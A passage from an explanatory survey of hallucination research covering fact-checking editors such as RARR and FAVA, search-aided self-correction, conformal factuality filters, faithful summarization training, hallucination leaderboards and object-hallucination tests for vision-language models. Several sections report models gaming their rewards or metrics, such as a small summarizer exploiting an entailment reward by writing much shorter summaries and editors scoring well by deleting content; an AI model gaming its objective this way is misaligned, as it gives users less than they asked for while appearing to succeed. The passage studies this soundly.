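A different model is less likely to have the same gaps. Du and colleagues paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 GSM8K problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and together they solved 17 after a debate. In one problem, a download restarts from the beginning after a 20-minute interruption, and both models initially got the total time wrong. ChatGPT reached the right answer, 160 minutes, after reading Bard's incorrect solution.

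The improvement over ChatGPT alone was only three problems. The experiment did not include a debate between two copies of ChatGPT, so it can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the extra responses. Giving three copies of ChatGPT different roles, such as professor, doctor and mathematician, also raised accuracy on the 100 MMLU questions from 71.1% to 74.2%, even though the roles added no knowledge.

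Mixing models is still a reasonable way to reduce shared errors, particularly if the models were trained on different data. But models trained on much of the same web text may have learned the same misconceptions, and a stronger model may switch to a weaker model's answer because it is worded confidently. When none of the models has learned a fact, discussion cannot supply it, so a checker needs a search engine or another outside source.

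## Checking and revising drafts against outside evidence

Checking a draft against outside evidence adds new ways to fail, because the software may search for the wrong thing, fail to find a relevant page or misinterpret what it finds.

### How RARR revises a sentence

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) designed *RARR*, a system that researches and revises a finished draft from any model. One of their examples is a draft about India's 7th Central Pay Commission that includes the sentence "It was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016." RARR would check and revise it in five steps.

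1. PaLM, a large Google model, writes questions about everything in the draft that needs checking. One might be "When did the commission submit its report?" The software samples questions three times and pools them.
2. For each question, the software takes five pages from Google Search, cuts them into passages of four sentences and keeps the most relevant passage. Here, the passage dates the report to November 19, 2015.
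3. PaLM writes down the answer implied by the draft (2016) and the answer implied by the passage (2015), then decides whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM picks out the words to change and rewrites them. The sentence now ends in "2015" and is otherwise the same. The software rejects very large edits.
5. The software attaches up to five passages that together best cover the questions.

### Comparison with a trained editor

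Gao and colleagues compared RARR with EFEC, a 2021 system by James Thorne and Andreas Vlachos that uses a model fine-tuned to correct text. Both editors received the same evidence for 150 drafts of each kind. Annotators judged whether the attached sources fully supported each sentence and whether the revision completely preserved the draft's intent.

| Drafts | Supported before | After EFEC | After RARR | Intent kept, EFEC | Intent kept, RARR |
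|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to Natural Questions | 35.4% | 48.3% | 43.4% | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning for yes/no questions | 24.5% | 51.7% | 31.5% | 6.0% | 92.6% |
| Replies in conversations | 13.2% | 48.7% | 28.3% | 39.7% | 95.6% |

On Natural Questions, EFEC raised the share of supported sentences by 12.9 points and RARR by 8.0, but EFEC often deleted most of the draft. It cut the passage on the pay commission to "The 7th central pay commission in India was created in 2014." The sources fully support that sentence, so it scores 100%, but the edit removed who led the commission and when it reported. An editor could even score 100% by replacing every draft with a random web page and citing that page.

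A fair test of revision therefore has to measure what the editor kept as well as what it fixed. Gao and colleagues set the preservation score to zero if a revision changes the draft's intent, and otherwise base it on how few characters changed. On Natural Questions, the harmonic mean of support and preservation was 57.0 for RARR and 17.1 for EFEC. This measure suits RARR, which they designed to make small edits, while EFEC was trained only on single sentences. The measure also penalizes an editor for rewriting a draft that is wrong throughout.

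After RARR's revisions, more than half the sentences in the Natural Questions drafts still lacked full support, partly because RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Some of these claims are too obvious to need a source, but others are hallucinations. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 drafts by hand until every sentence had support, the drafts still scored 88% on preservation, so light editing could have fixed far more than RARR did.

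### Failures in extraction, search and judgment

A checker can miss an error because it never looks for one there. RARR's questions covered every point in more than 80% of the 40 drafts that Gao and colleagues inspected. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such questions as a weak point. In its example, a draft calls Mount Rainier one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes, but the system asks how tall it is. The paper's method, FIDES, splits the draft into single facts and searches for each one. It first replaces pronouns with names, because a search for "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" may not find anything about Mount Rainier.

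An automatic score measured how well the sources supported drafts in a test with GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions. Before editing, FIDES scored 66.5 and RARR scored 50.8. After editing, they scored 68.1 and 55.6. FIDES's advantage therefore came from finding more support for the original draft, and its edits added less than two points.

Searching for a statement tends to find pages that repeat it, so finding more support is not always good. When Gao and colleagues searched with a sentence claiming that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that made the same claim. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

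Search also works better for some claims than others. RARR did best on claims about distinct people, films and events, and worse on general statements such as "Video games require electricity", which web pages rarely state.

Even after finding a page, the model can misjudge what it implies. One draft correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page advertising reruns on another channel, MeTV, and changed the draft to name MeTV as the original broadcaster. Such errors are more likely when the agreement check is skipped. Without the check, RARR changed a claim that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef to say that ships' ballast water had, based on a general page about invasive species.

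A correct edit can also leave the rest of the draft inconsistent. RARR changed the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but kept the draft's conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

### Search as a tool for self-correction

Models that review their answers without help often make them worse. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested whether search changes this. The model answers a question step by step, then writes Google queries and reads short extracts from the results. It uses these to criticize and rewrite its answer, for up to three rounds. The table shows the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched a reference answer, on 500 questions from each set.

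| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Vote among ten answers | 52.6% | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| CRITIC, model writes its own "evidence" | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| CRITIC with Google | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |

Most of the improvement on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA came from the search results rather than the extra rounds of review. On TriviaQA, a simple vote did as well as searching.

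CRITIC probably also changed some right answers to wrong ones. When Gou and colleagues used it to revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, accuracy on AmbigNQ reached 69.6%. In practice, no one knows beforehand which answers are wrong, so the 62.0% it reached without this restriction is the realistic figure.

### Training a model to find and fix errors

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, trained a dedicated editor called FAVA. They took about 35,000 accurate passages and had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors of six types:

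- a wrong name, date or other entity
- a wrong relation, such as "acquired" for "was acquired by"
- a sentence that is false as a whole
- an invented person or thing
- an opinion stated as fact
- a claim that nobody can verify

A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then learned to mark and undo each error using Wikipedia passages. The next table gives FActScores for biographies before and after editing.

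| Editor | Biographies by ChatGPT | Biographies by Alpaca 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 62.7% | 43.9% |
| FAVA | 70.0% | 51.8% |

Even with evidence, ChatGPT made its own biographies less accurate when it revised them. Mishra and colleagues found that it often confused the error types and marked too many statements as false or subjective. FAVA did better, but it deletes claims it cannot correct. Because FActScore measures only precision, part of the gain may come from saying less, as with EFEC.

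FAVA's results also depend on the passages it retrieves. In a separate test on Alpaca 13B's biographies, it raised the score by 1.7 points with one retrieved passage, 4.5 with five, and 7.6 when the software always included the introduction to the person's own article. Invented things are especially hard to detect with only a few passages. FAVA's F1 score for detecting them was 16.7 out of 100 on one model's text and 52.2 on another's.

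Newer work suggests that small editors remain competitive. In *FRED* (2025), Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, detected errors in FAVA's dataset better than OpenAI's o3 did. However, Phi-4 was fine-tuned on the error categories, while o3 was not fine-tuned for the task.

### Timing and cost

A system can also check claims while it is writing. Huang describes methods that draft the next sentence, search for evidence if some of its tokens have low confidence, and then rewrite it. This can stop an error before later sentences build on it, as in the Homer Simpson example. A full draft gives the search more context, but it may contain more false assumptions. Other methods choose short supporting passages before writing each sentence. The result then takes less work to check, but the system may leave out a fact if it overlooks the passage that supports it.

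Checking a finished draft is slow because each step depends on earlier ones. For a draft with four questions and one error, RARR needs about eight calls to PaLM (three to write questions, four to compare answers and one to edit) and four searches. It must make the comparisons one at a time because each uses the draft as edited so far. Gao and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation and suggest training a smaller model to do the work.

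In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Binary RAR, found that a small model can judge claims as well as or better than much larger language models. They tested DeBERTa, a model with 184 million parameters that estimates whether a document supports a claim, on claims in biographies. According to the abstract, the larger models need over 100 times as much computation, but the paper's own estimates for a fixed amount of text imply about 29 times as much for gpt-oss-20b and 67 times for Qwen3-8B. Some of the tests asked the larger model five times and averaged its scores, which might explain the difference. The team gave every scorer a suitable document, so the comparison leaves out failures of search.

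### Conformal factuality

None of these systems comes with an estimate of how often its final answers will contain an error. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set a target for this error rate in advance. Their method splits a draft into claims, scores each one for confidence, deletes the low-scoring claims and merges the rest. The score can come from any source, but in their best version it is the number of times the claim recurs in five other answers from the same model. They set the threshold for deletion using outside evidence, in the form of a calibration set of answers whose claims people have already checked.

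For each calibration answer, the software finds the lowest score threshold above which every claim is correct. The scores in this example are invented.

| Claim about Abraham Lincoln | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| He was the 16th US president | 0.9 | yes |
| He led the Union in the Civil War | 0.8 | yes |
| He was born in Idaho | 0.4 | no |
| He worked as a lawyer | 0.3 | yes |

This answer needs a threshold of 0.4, which also removes the true claim that Lincoln was a lawyer. Suppose nine calibration answers need thresholds of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the developer accepts an error rate α of 20%. With *n* calibration answers, the rule is to use the threshold at position

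(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

in the ordered list. Here that is the eighth, 0.7. A new answer also has a threshold that it needs, and if it comes from the same source as the others, that threshold is equally likely to fall at any of ten positions among the nine. In eight of the ten cases it is no higher than 0.7, so the filtered answer contains no errors. In general,

1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

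The lower limit requires the calibration and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same pool. The upper limit also requires that no two calibration answers need the same threshold. Both limits require that merging the claims adds no new ones.

The guarantee is an average over new questions and possible calibration sets, so it does not give each answer an 80% chance of being correct. A system could meet the target by being right about nearly all famous people and wrong about many obscure ones. Results also vary with the calibration set. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions into halves, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

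"Correct" here means correct according to whoever labelled the calibration claims. Mohri and Hashimoto did the labelling themselves, checking claims with Google and accepting subjective statements as correct. If an automatic checker provides the labels, the method guarantees only that the remaining claims will satisfy that checker.

The guarantee also doesn't cover usefulness, since an empty answer contains no errors. The table gives approximate results for GPT-4.

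| Test | Answers with no errors, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

The biographies score so low at first because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. Filtering leaves most of them shorter but still informative. Unlike RARR, filtering can only delete a wrong date, not correct it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning steps.

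### When the guarantee breaks

Chen and colleagues tested the filter on cases that differed from the calibration set by calibrating it on claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to claims by Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, especially on mathematics and at strict targets. Some DeBERTa-style scorers still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they were less reliable with other models.

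In another test, the team replaced some of the true claims in new answers with plausible falsehoods. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as the number of falsehoods grew. Adding falsehoods to the calibration set at the same rate brought the share back to the target, but it made the threshold so strict that many more answers came out empty. A developer would also have to know the rate in advance, and underestimating it left the share far below the target.

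*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that running the model with different settings after calibration can change its confidence scores, even on the same kinds of question. A threshold set under the old settings may then no longer guarantee the intended error rate.

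## Faithful summaries and descriptions of data

When a model summarizes an article or describes a table, the user supplies the evidence, so a checker does not have to search for it and only has to decide whether it supports each statement. This standard is stricter than truth, because a true statement fails if the source does not support it.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of error in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Intrinsic errors misstate something in the source, while extrinsic errors add something the source does not contain. Their examples below are summaries of an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The example about a French writer comes from Filippova's *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), and the football example is invented.

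| Error | Summary of an article | Description of a table |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The article names Sadiq Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival, but the summary calls Khan a "former London mayor" | The table says a man played for Juventus and managed Roma, but the description says he managed Juventus |
| Extrinsic | The summary calls the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", a first name that appears nowhere in the article | The table gives a person's profession but no nationality, and the description says "French writer" |

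Maynez and colleagues had annotators check four systems' summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained an error. Most errors added information that was not in the article, and over 90% of these additions were false.

Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true information that is missing from its source. The Goldsmith article did not give the year of the election, but the BBC's own summary and one model's summary correctly gave it as 2016. Maynez and colleagues would accept an addition like this if it improves the summary. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, count true additions as errors. Accepting them makes checking harder, because the checker again needs evidence from outside the source. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations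 in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) provides 800 annotated summaries for testing whether software can tell true additions from false ones.

### Errors in the training examples

Models learn to add facts partly because their training examples add them. XSum, the collection of BBC articles in Maynez and colleagues' study, treats the first sentence of each article as its summary and the rest as the source. Journalists often put facts in the first sentence that they do not repeat later. Raters in a study by Roit and colleagues looked at these reference summaries for 100 articles and judged only 23.6% to be fully supported.

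Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, found the same problem in Gigaword, a dataset for writing headlines from articles' first sentences. Of 300 headlines they read, 35% contained facts that were not in the first sentence. One article began with the news that Microsoft was unveiling an operating system, and the headline added that it would be available on Thursday. To do well on such examples, a model has to give days of the week a high probability even when the source mentions none, so it will also invent dates for other articles.

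Descriptions of tables can also contain information missing from the table. WikiBio pairs tables of biographical facts with sentences from Wikipedia, and Filippova cites an earlier finding that 62% of these sentences have this problem.

Faulty references also distort evaluation. The older metrics ROUGE and BLEU count words shared with the reference, so a model can score higher by reproducing its unsupported facts. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) introduced PARENT, which also compares the output with the table. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that PARENT's precision counts a phrase as correct if either the reference or the table supports it, while its recall measures coverage only of content found in both. Filippova points out that PARENT can still reward a phrase that matches the reference but has no support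 in the table.

### Filtering and loss truncation

Faulty examples can be removed, but this also removes useful ones. When Filippova trained a model on only the cleanest fifth of WikiBio, PARENT precision barely changed, from 75.9 to 76.3, and recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. Roit and colleagues filtered XSum with a classifier that predicts whether the article supports the summary, which left 60% of the examples. The same classifier then classified 74.5% of the trained model's summaries as supported, up from 63.9%. Human raters were much stricter and approved 31.3%, up from 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

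Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation selects examples during training instead:

1. Train the model on all the examples, so that it learns to write fluently and its losses become informative.
2. Track the losses of recent examples and find the threshold that a chosen fraction *c* of them exceed.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for every example above the threshold.

This works to the extent that unsupported facts are hard to predict. On Gigaword, headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. But with *c* at 0.6, training excluded 60% of the headlines, which must have included many sound ones.

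Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information the article contained. Loss truncation scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. However, Kang and Hashimoto also sampled many headlines from the truncated model and picked one from the most probable tenth. They did not apply this selection to the ordinary model, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of truncation. The selection also cut the headlines' diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12.

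### Control codes

Filippova keeps every training example and labels it with a control code, a tag that tells the model how much the reference adds to the source. One measure is the share of words in the reference that do not appear in the source table. This unfairly penalizes paraphrases and simple inferences, such as calling someone a footballer because the table lists his clubs.

Her other measure compares two models trained on the same descriptions, only one of which is also given the tables. A word counts as unsupported if the model with the table predicts a different word and assigns the actual word a lower probability than the model without the table does. Suppose a table lists the profession "writer" and the description says "is a French writer". After "is a", the model with the table predicts "writer", while the other model leaves some probability for nationalities, so "French" counts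 as unsupported. A description's score is the share of its words that are unsupported.

The scores divide the examples into five groups, each with its own tag. During training, the tag precedes the table, so the model can learn to associate unsupported details with the higher tags. When the model is in use, the software always supplies the lowest tag. Human raters compared the results on 200 tables.

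| Training | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags from two models | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

With tags from the two models, the descriptions became more faithful and covered as many cells. Tagging worked much better than filtering and requires no change to the model's design. Control codes seem less effective for summaries. On XSum, 71.6% of summaries from a model trained with codes passed Roit and colleagues' classifier, slightly fewer than with filtering. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) argues that one code per example is too coarse, because a reference usually departs from its source only at particular words.

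### Rewarding entailment

Training on cleaner examples does not directly penalize a model for its own unsupported statements. Context-aware decoding strengthens the source's influence during generation, but other methods train the model to be faithful. CLIFF, a 2021 method by Shuyang Cao and Lu Wang, uses contrastive pairs to train a model to distinguish reference summaries from deliberately corrupted ones. On the XSum dataset, many of those references are themselves unfaithful, and Roit and colleagues' raters found only 28.3% of CLIFF's summaries fully supported.

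Roit and colleagues' own method needs no references during reinforcement learning. They start with a summarizer that has already had ordinary training and reward it when the article entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the article is. The total reward for a summary is

r = (1 − α) × log P(entailment) + α × log [π₀(summary) / π(summary)]

A classifier estimates the probability of entailment. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and α sets the balance. The table gives results for a summarizer with 11 billion weights.

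| Training | Classifier: entailed | Raters: supported | Raters: covers main points | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

The share of supported summaries doubled, and raters thought the summaries covered the main points better. But the classifier approved almost every summary from the last model, while raters approved just over half. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as names, numbers and job titles, and the classifier had accepted most of them. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on world knowledge, which would make it especially likely to miss additions that are true but not in the source text.

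The model also became more faithful by giving less information. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's label changed during training. In 27 of them, the model had left out a detail, such as the crime for which two people were arrested. In 13, it had become vaguer, such as by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". A much smaller model, with 220 million weights, exploited the reward by writing summaries half as long as the references.

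### Preferences from several imperfect metrics

Two metrics with different weaknesses may catch errors that either would miss alone. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) uses two lightweight metrics to choose preference pairs, without human labels or reference summaries.

Ye and colleagues have the model write two similar summaries of each source. These are either the two most probable beam search results, or the most probable one and the greedy decoding result. Two metrics then score each summary. SBERTScore finds the source sentence closest in meaning to each summary sentence and averages the similarities, while SummaC estimates whether the source sentences entail the summary. The researchers keep a pair for DPO training only if both metrics score the same summary higher. This filter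 removed 27% to 37% of the pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

The experiments tested four models on XSum and on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts. AlignScore, a metric not used in training, measured how well the sources supported the summaries. The last column shows the results of GPT-4o-mini's comparisons of overall summary quality, using 500 sources from each dataset.

| Model | XSum AlignScore | TL;DR AlignScore | New summary preferred (XSum / TL;DR) |
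|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4B | 61.9 → 86.6 | 84.9 → 94.2 | 51% / 47% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 59.7 → 75.8 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 44% / 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 86.1 → 88.7 | 91.4 → 93.5 | 42% / 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 82.5 → 83.2 | 89.1 → 90.9 | 39% / 41% |

The large gains on XSum came from the two older models, which had first been trained on the dataset's faulty reference summaries. The two newer models had not, and were far more faithful from the start. GPT-J is larger than Llama 3.2, so size cannot explain the difference, though better pretraining might. For a recent model that writes summaries from instructions alone, a realistic gain is one to three points.

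Using both metrics was more reliable than using one. Llama scored 85.0 on XSum with SBERTScore alone, 87.5 with both metrics, and 88.7 with both metrics and the agreement filter. On TL;DR, however, the filter slightly lowered the scores of BART and GPT-J. It was also important that the paired summaries be similar. BART scored only 72.0 on XSum when the second summary came from random sampling, probably because the errors in such summaries were too easy to recognize.

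GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the summaries generated before training because they contained more detail. The study included no human ratings, and Roit and colleagues' results show how far automatic scores can exceed human ones.

### Copying from the source

A summarizer can avoid most errors by copying sentences, so a higher faithfulness score may only mean that it rewords less. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested for this with control models that differed only in how much they copied. They sorted Gigaword's training examples by the share of headline words found in the source, then trained one model on each quarter. People judged 71.8% of headlines from the model that copied least to be faithful, compared with 89.2% from the model that copied most.

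A method improves on copying only if it beats a control model that copies equally often. The last column below gives an estimate of that control's score, linearly interpolated from the four models' results. DAE, a method by Tanya Goyal and Greg Durrett, trains only on words that a metric labels as supported.

| Method | Words copied | Faithful | Control with equal copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
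| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods gained mainly by copying more, but the estimates support only the narrower conclusion that neither loss truncation nor DAE beat the controls. The extra copying in loss truncation would account for less than one point of its four-point gain. The rest of the gain arises because the ordinary model did worse than expected for the amount it copied.

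The selector, which Ladhak and colleagues developed, takes one headline from each control model and chooses the least copied one that a classifier judges faithful. When people chose instead, 98% of the headlines were faithful and only 63.6% of the words were copied. The candidates therefore nearly always included a faithful rewording, and the difficulty was recognizing it.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied copying without retraining. During decoding, they multiplied a summary's probability by

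2^(−L²/h²)

for each copied stretch of *L* words. With *h* at 4, copying four words in a row halves the probability and copying eight divides it by 16. Inverting the factor rewards copying instead. They then compared models at the point where half of each summary was reworded, by a measure that combines several kinds of overlap. At that level, people judged 84.4% of sampled sentences faithful for a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, but only 56.7% for one trained on XSum. Copying therefore does not explain the whole difference between them.

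Another comparison suggests that unsupported facts in the training summaries make models less faithful. Dreyer and colleagues trained two models on the same summaries of news stories but cut the source articles to 800 words for one and 500 for the other. The shorter articles left more facts in the summaries unsupported, and the model trained on them scored 64.4% for faithfulness, compared with 68.9% for the other model at the same degree of rewording. The second model also had less text to work from in the test, which may account for part of the drop.

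Roit and colleagues' entailment reward increased copying only modestly. The share of summary words found in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, and the copied stretches remained very short. Ye and colleagues report no measure of copying, even though SBERTScore gives its highest score to a sentence copied word for word. Some of BART's 25-point gain on XSum could therefore come from copying.

### Leaderboards and their judges

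Since 2023, Vectara, a company that develops AI search tools, has ranked models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements. Its original leaderboard uses a small detection model called HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) acknowledges that such detectors, and language models acting as judges, still struggle to identify hallucinations. The paper therefore introduces FaithJudge, a language-model judge that receives examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The FaithJudge leaderboard covers summaries, descriptions of data and answers based on supplied documents. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists these hallucination rates, among others.

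| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| Grok 3 | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.7% |

All of these models have since been superseded, so the table shows rates from early 2025, not current ones. Vectara has introduced a harder test, designed to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to dev.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page, it uses more than 7,700 unpublished articles of up to 24,000 words, and Vectara last updated it in May 2026. The current detector, HHEM-2.3, may also give different results from the version that outsiders can download. A model's rate can therefore change between leaderboards even if the model stays the same.

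Ye and colleagues' results show how much a model's measured faithfulness can depend on the dataset and the metric. By AlignScore, GPT-J was less faithful than BART on XSum but more faithful on TL;DR, though each model was trained separately for the two datasets. FactCC, another automatic metric, scored BART higher on TL;DR too, at 43.2 to GPT-J's 30.9. Training GPT-J on XSum with a rule that always preferred beam-search summaries lowered its AlignScore from 59.7 to 53.5 but raised its FactCC score from 62.4 to 73.8.

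## Invented objects and attributes in image descriptions

Most research on hallucination in image descriptions is about object hallucination, in which a model names something that is not in the image, such as a fork beside a plate. Models also get attributes and relations wrong, such as the material of a boat or which way someone is throwing a ball.

### How an image enters a language model

A vision-language model joins a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, to an ordinary language model. A connecting network converts the vectors into image tokens, which the language model processes alongside the user's text. Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, then together on captioned images, and finally fine-tune the combined model on instructions about images. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive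 Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that the image enters only at the input. A language model that learned to write from text alone then produces the description, and when the visual evidence is weak, it may fall back on what usually appears in such scenes.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found signs that four early models tended to invent objects that often appear with those in the photo. They used photos from MS COCO, a collection in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. When a photo contained a dining table, 56% to 66% of the objects the models invented were among the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables.

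The training data may add to the problem. Text-only language models wrote many of the image descriptions used for fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues suspect that these descriptions include details that aren't in the images. A model trained on them would learn to add such details, much as summarizers trained on faulty reference summaries learn to add facts.

### POPE and CHAIR

Li and colleagues also created POPE, a test made up of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions name an object that is in the photo. The other half name an absent object, chosen at random (the random setting), from the most common objects in the collection (popular), or from the objects that most often appear with those in the photo (adversarial). A widely used version has 27,000 questions about photos from three collections.

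On POPE, a model that always answers yes is right half the time and never misses an object, which gives it an F1 score of 67 out of 100. The original LLaVA came close to this in the random setting, where it answered yes 95% of the time and had an accuracy of 54% and an F1 score of 69. POPE results therefore mean little without the share of yes answers.

CHAIR, which *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced, scores free descriptions. Software finds the objects that each caption mentions and compares them with people's labels and captions for the image:

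CHAIR-I = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = captions with an invented object / all captions

Suppose one caption correctly mentions a table and a chair but adds a cup that is not in the image, and another correctly mentions a dog and a frisbee. One of the five objects mentioned is invented, so CHAIR-I is 20%, and one of the two captions includes an invented object, so CHAIR-S is 50%.

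Neither POPE nor CHAIR checks colours, materials, positions or actions. POPE covers only the objects named in its questions, and a model that answers yes/no questions well may still invent objects when it writes freely. CHAIR recognizes only the 80 COCO categories and a fixed list of synonyms, so an invented lighthouse would not count. It also favours short captions. In the table below, the left-hand figures come from asking for "a short caption" and the right-hand figures from asking for "a brief description".

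| Model | Average caption length | CHAIR-I | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 → 98.5 | 14.8% → 30.2% | 25.4% → 76.8% |
| LLaVA | 64.3 → 90.7 | 10.5% → 18.8% | 32.7% → 62.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 → 116.2 | 6.7% → 9.2% | 9.5% → 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 → 7.5 | 2.6% → 2.5% | 3.7% → 3.4% |

InstructBLIP looks far more reliable than the other models, but its captions also contain far less. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore pairs CHAIR with recall, the share of the labelled objects that a caption mentions.

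CHAIR-I also rose with length in three of the models, so longer captions mentioned more objects and a larger share of those objects were invented. This fits the common explanation that models attend less to the image as their own text grows. However, longer descriptions also have to cover smaller and less distinct things, which could produce the same pattern.

### Contrasting a clear image with a distorted one

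Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) tries to remove guesses that do not depend on the image. The software adds random noise to a copy of the image, runs the model on both versions and combines the scores for each possible next token:

new score = (1 + α) × score with clear image − α × score with distorted image

The formula is the same as in context-aware decoding, with an image in place of the passage. Suppose "fork" scores 2.0 with the clear image and 1.9 with the distorted one, while "cup" scores 1.8 and 0.8. With α at 1, "fork" gets a final score of 2.1 and "cup" gets 2.8, so the model writes "cup". Like other contrastive methods, this one considers only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction (usually a tenth) of the top token's.

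*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) reported that VCD raised accuracy on one set of adversarial POPE questions from 75.5% to 80.0% for Qwen-VL and from 75.1% to 76.1% for LLaVA-1.5. VCD requires a second prediction for every token. A later variant, self-introspective decoding (SID), reduces the extra computation by keeping only the least informative image tokens for the second prediction.

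### The critique of the POPE results

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that VCD and similar methods do not reduce hallucination. They attribute the gains on POPE to a change in how often the model answers yes and to a shift from random sampling to near-greedy decoding.

VCD is based on the assumption that a distorted image makes a model invent more objects. But when Yin and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 distorted photos from COCO, the main effect was that it answered "yes" less often, with the share of "yes" answers in the random setting falling from 39.2% to 28.2%. Subtracting the scores from the distorted image therefore makes a final answer of "yes" more likely, which raises accuracy if the model was answering "yes" too rarely.

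A test of this explanation used a rule unrelated to the image: answer yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on COCO with greedy decoding. The last column is calculated from the other two, given that half the questions name absent objects.

| Setting | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes answers | Absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.1% |
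| Random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 7.8% |
| Random | Yes if close | 89.6% | 44.2% | 4.6% |
| Adversarial | Greedy | 83.6% | 42.6% | 9.0% |
| Adversarial | VCD | 81.9% | 53.1% | 21.2% |
| Adversarial | Yes if close | 83.6% | 50.1% | 16.5% |

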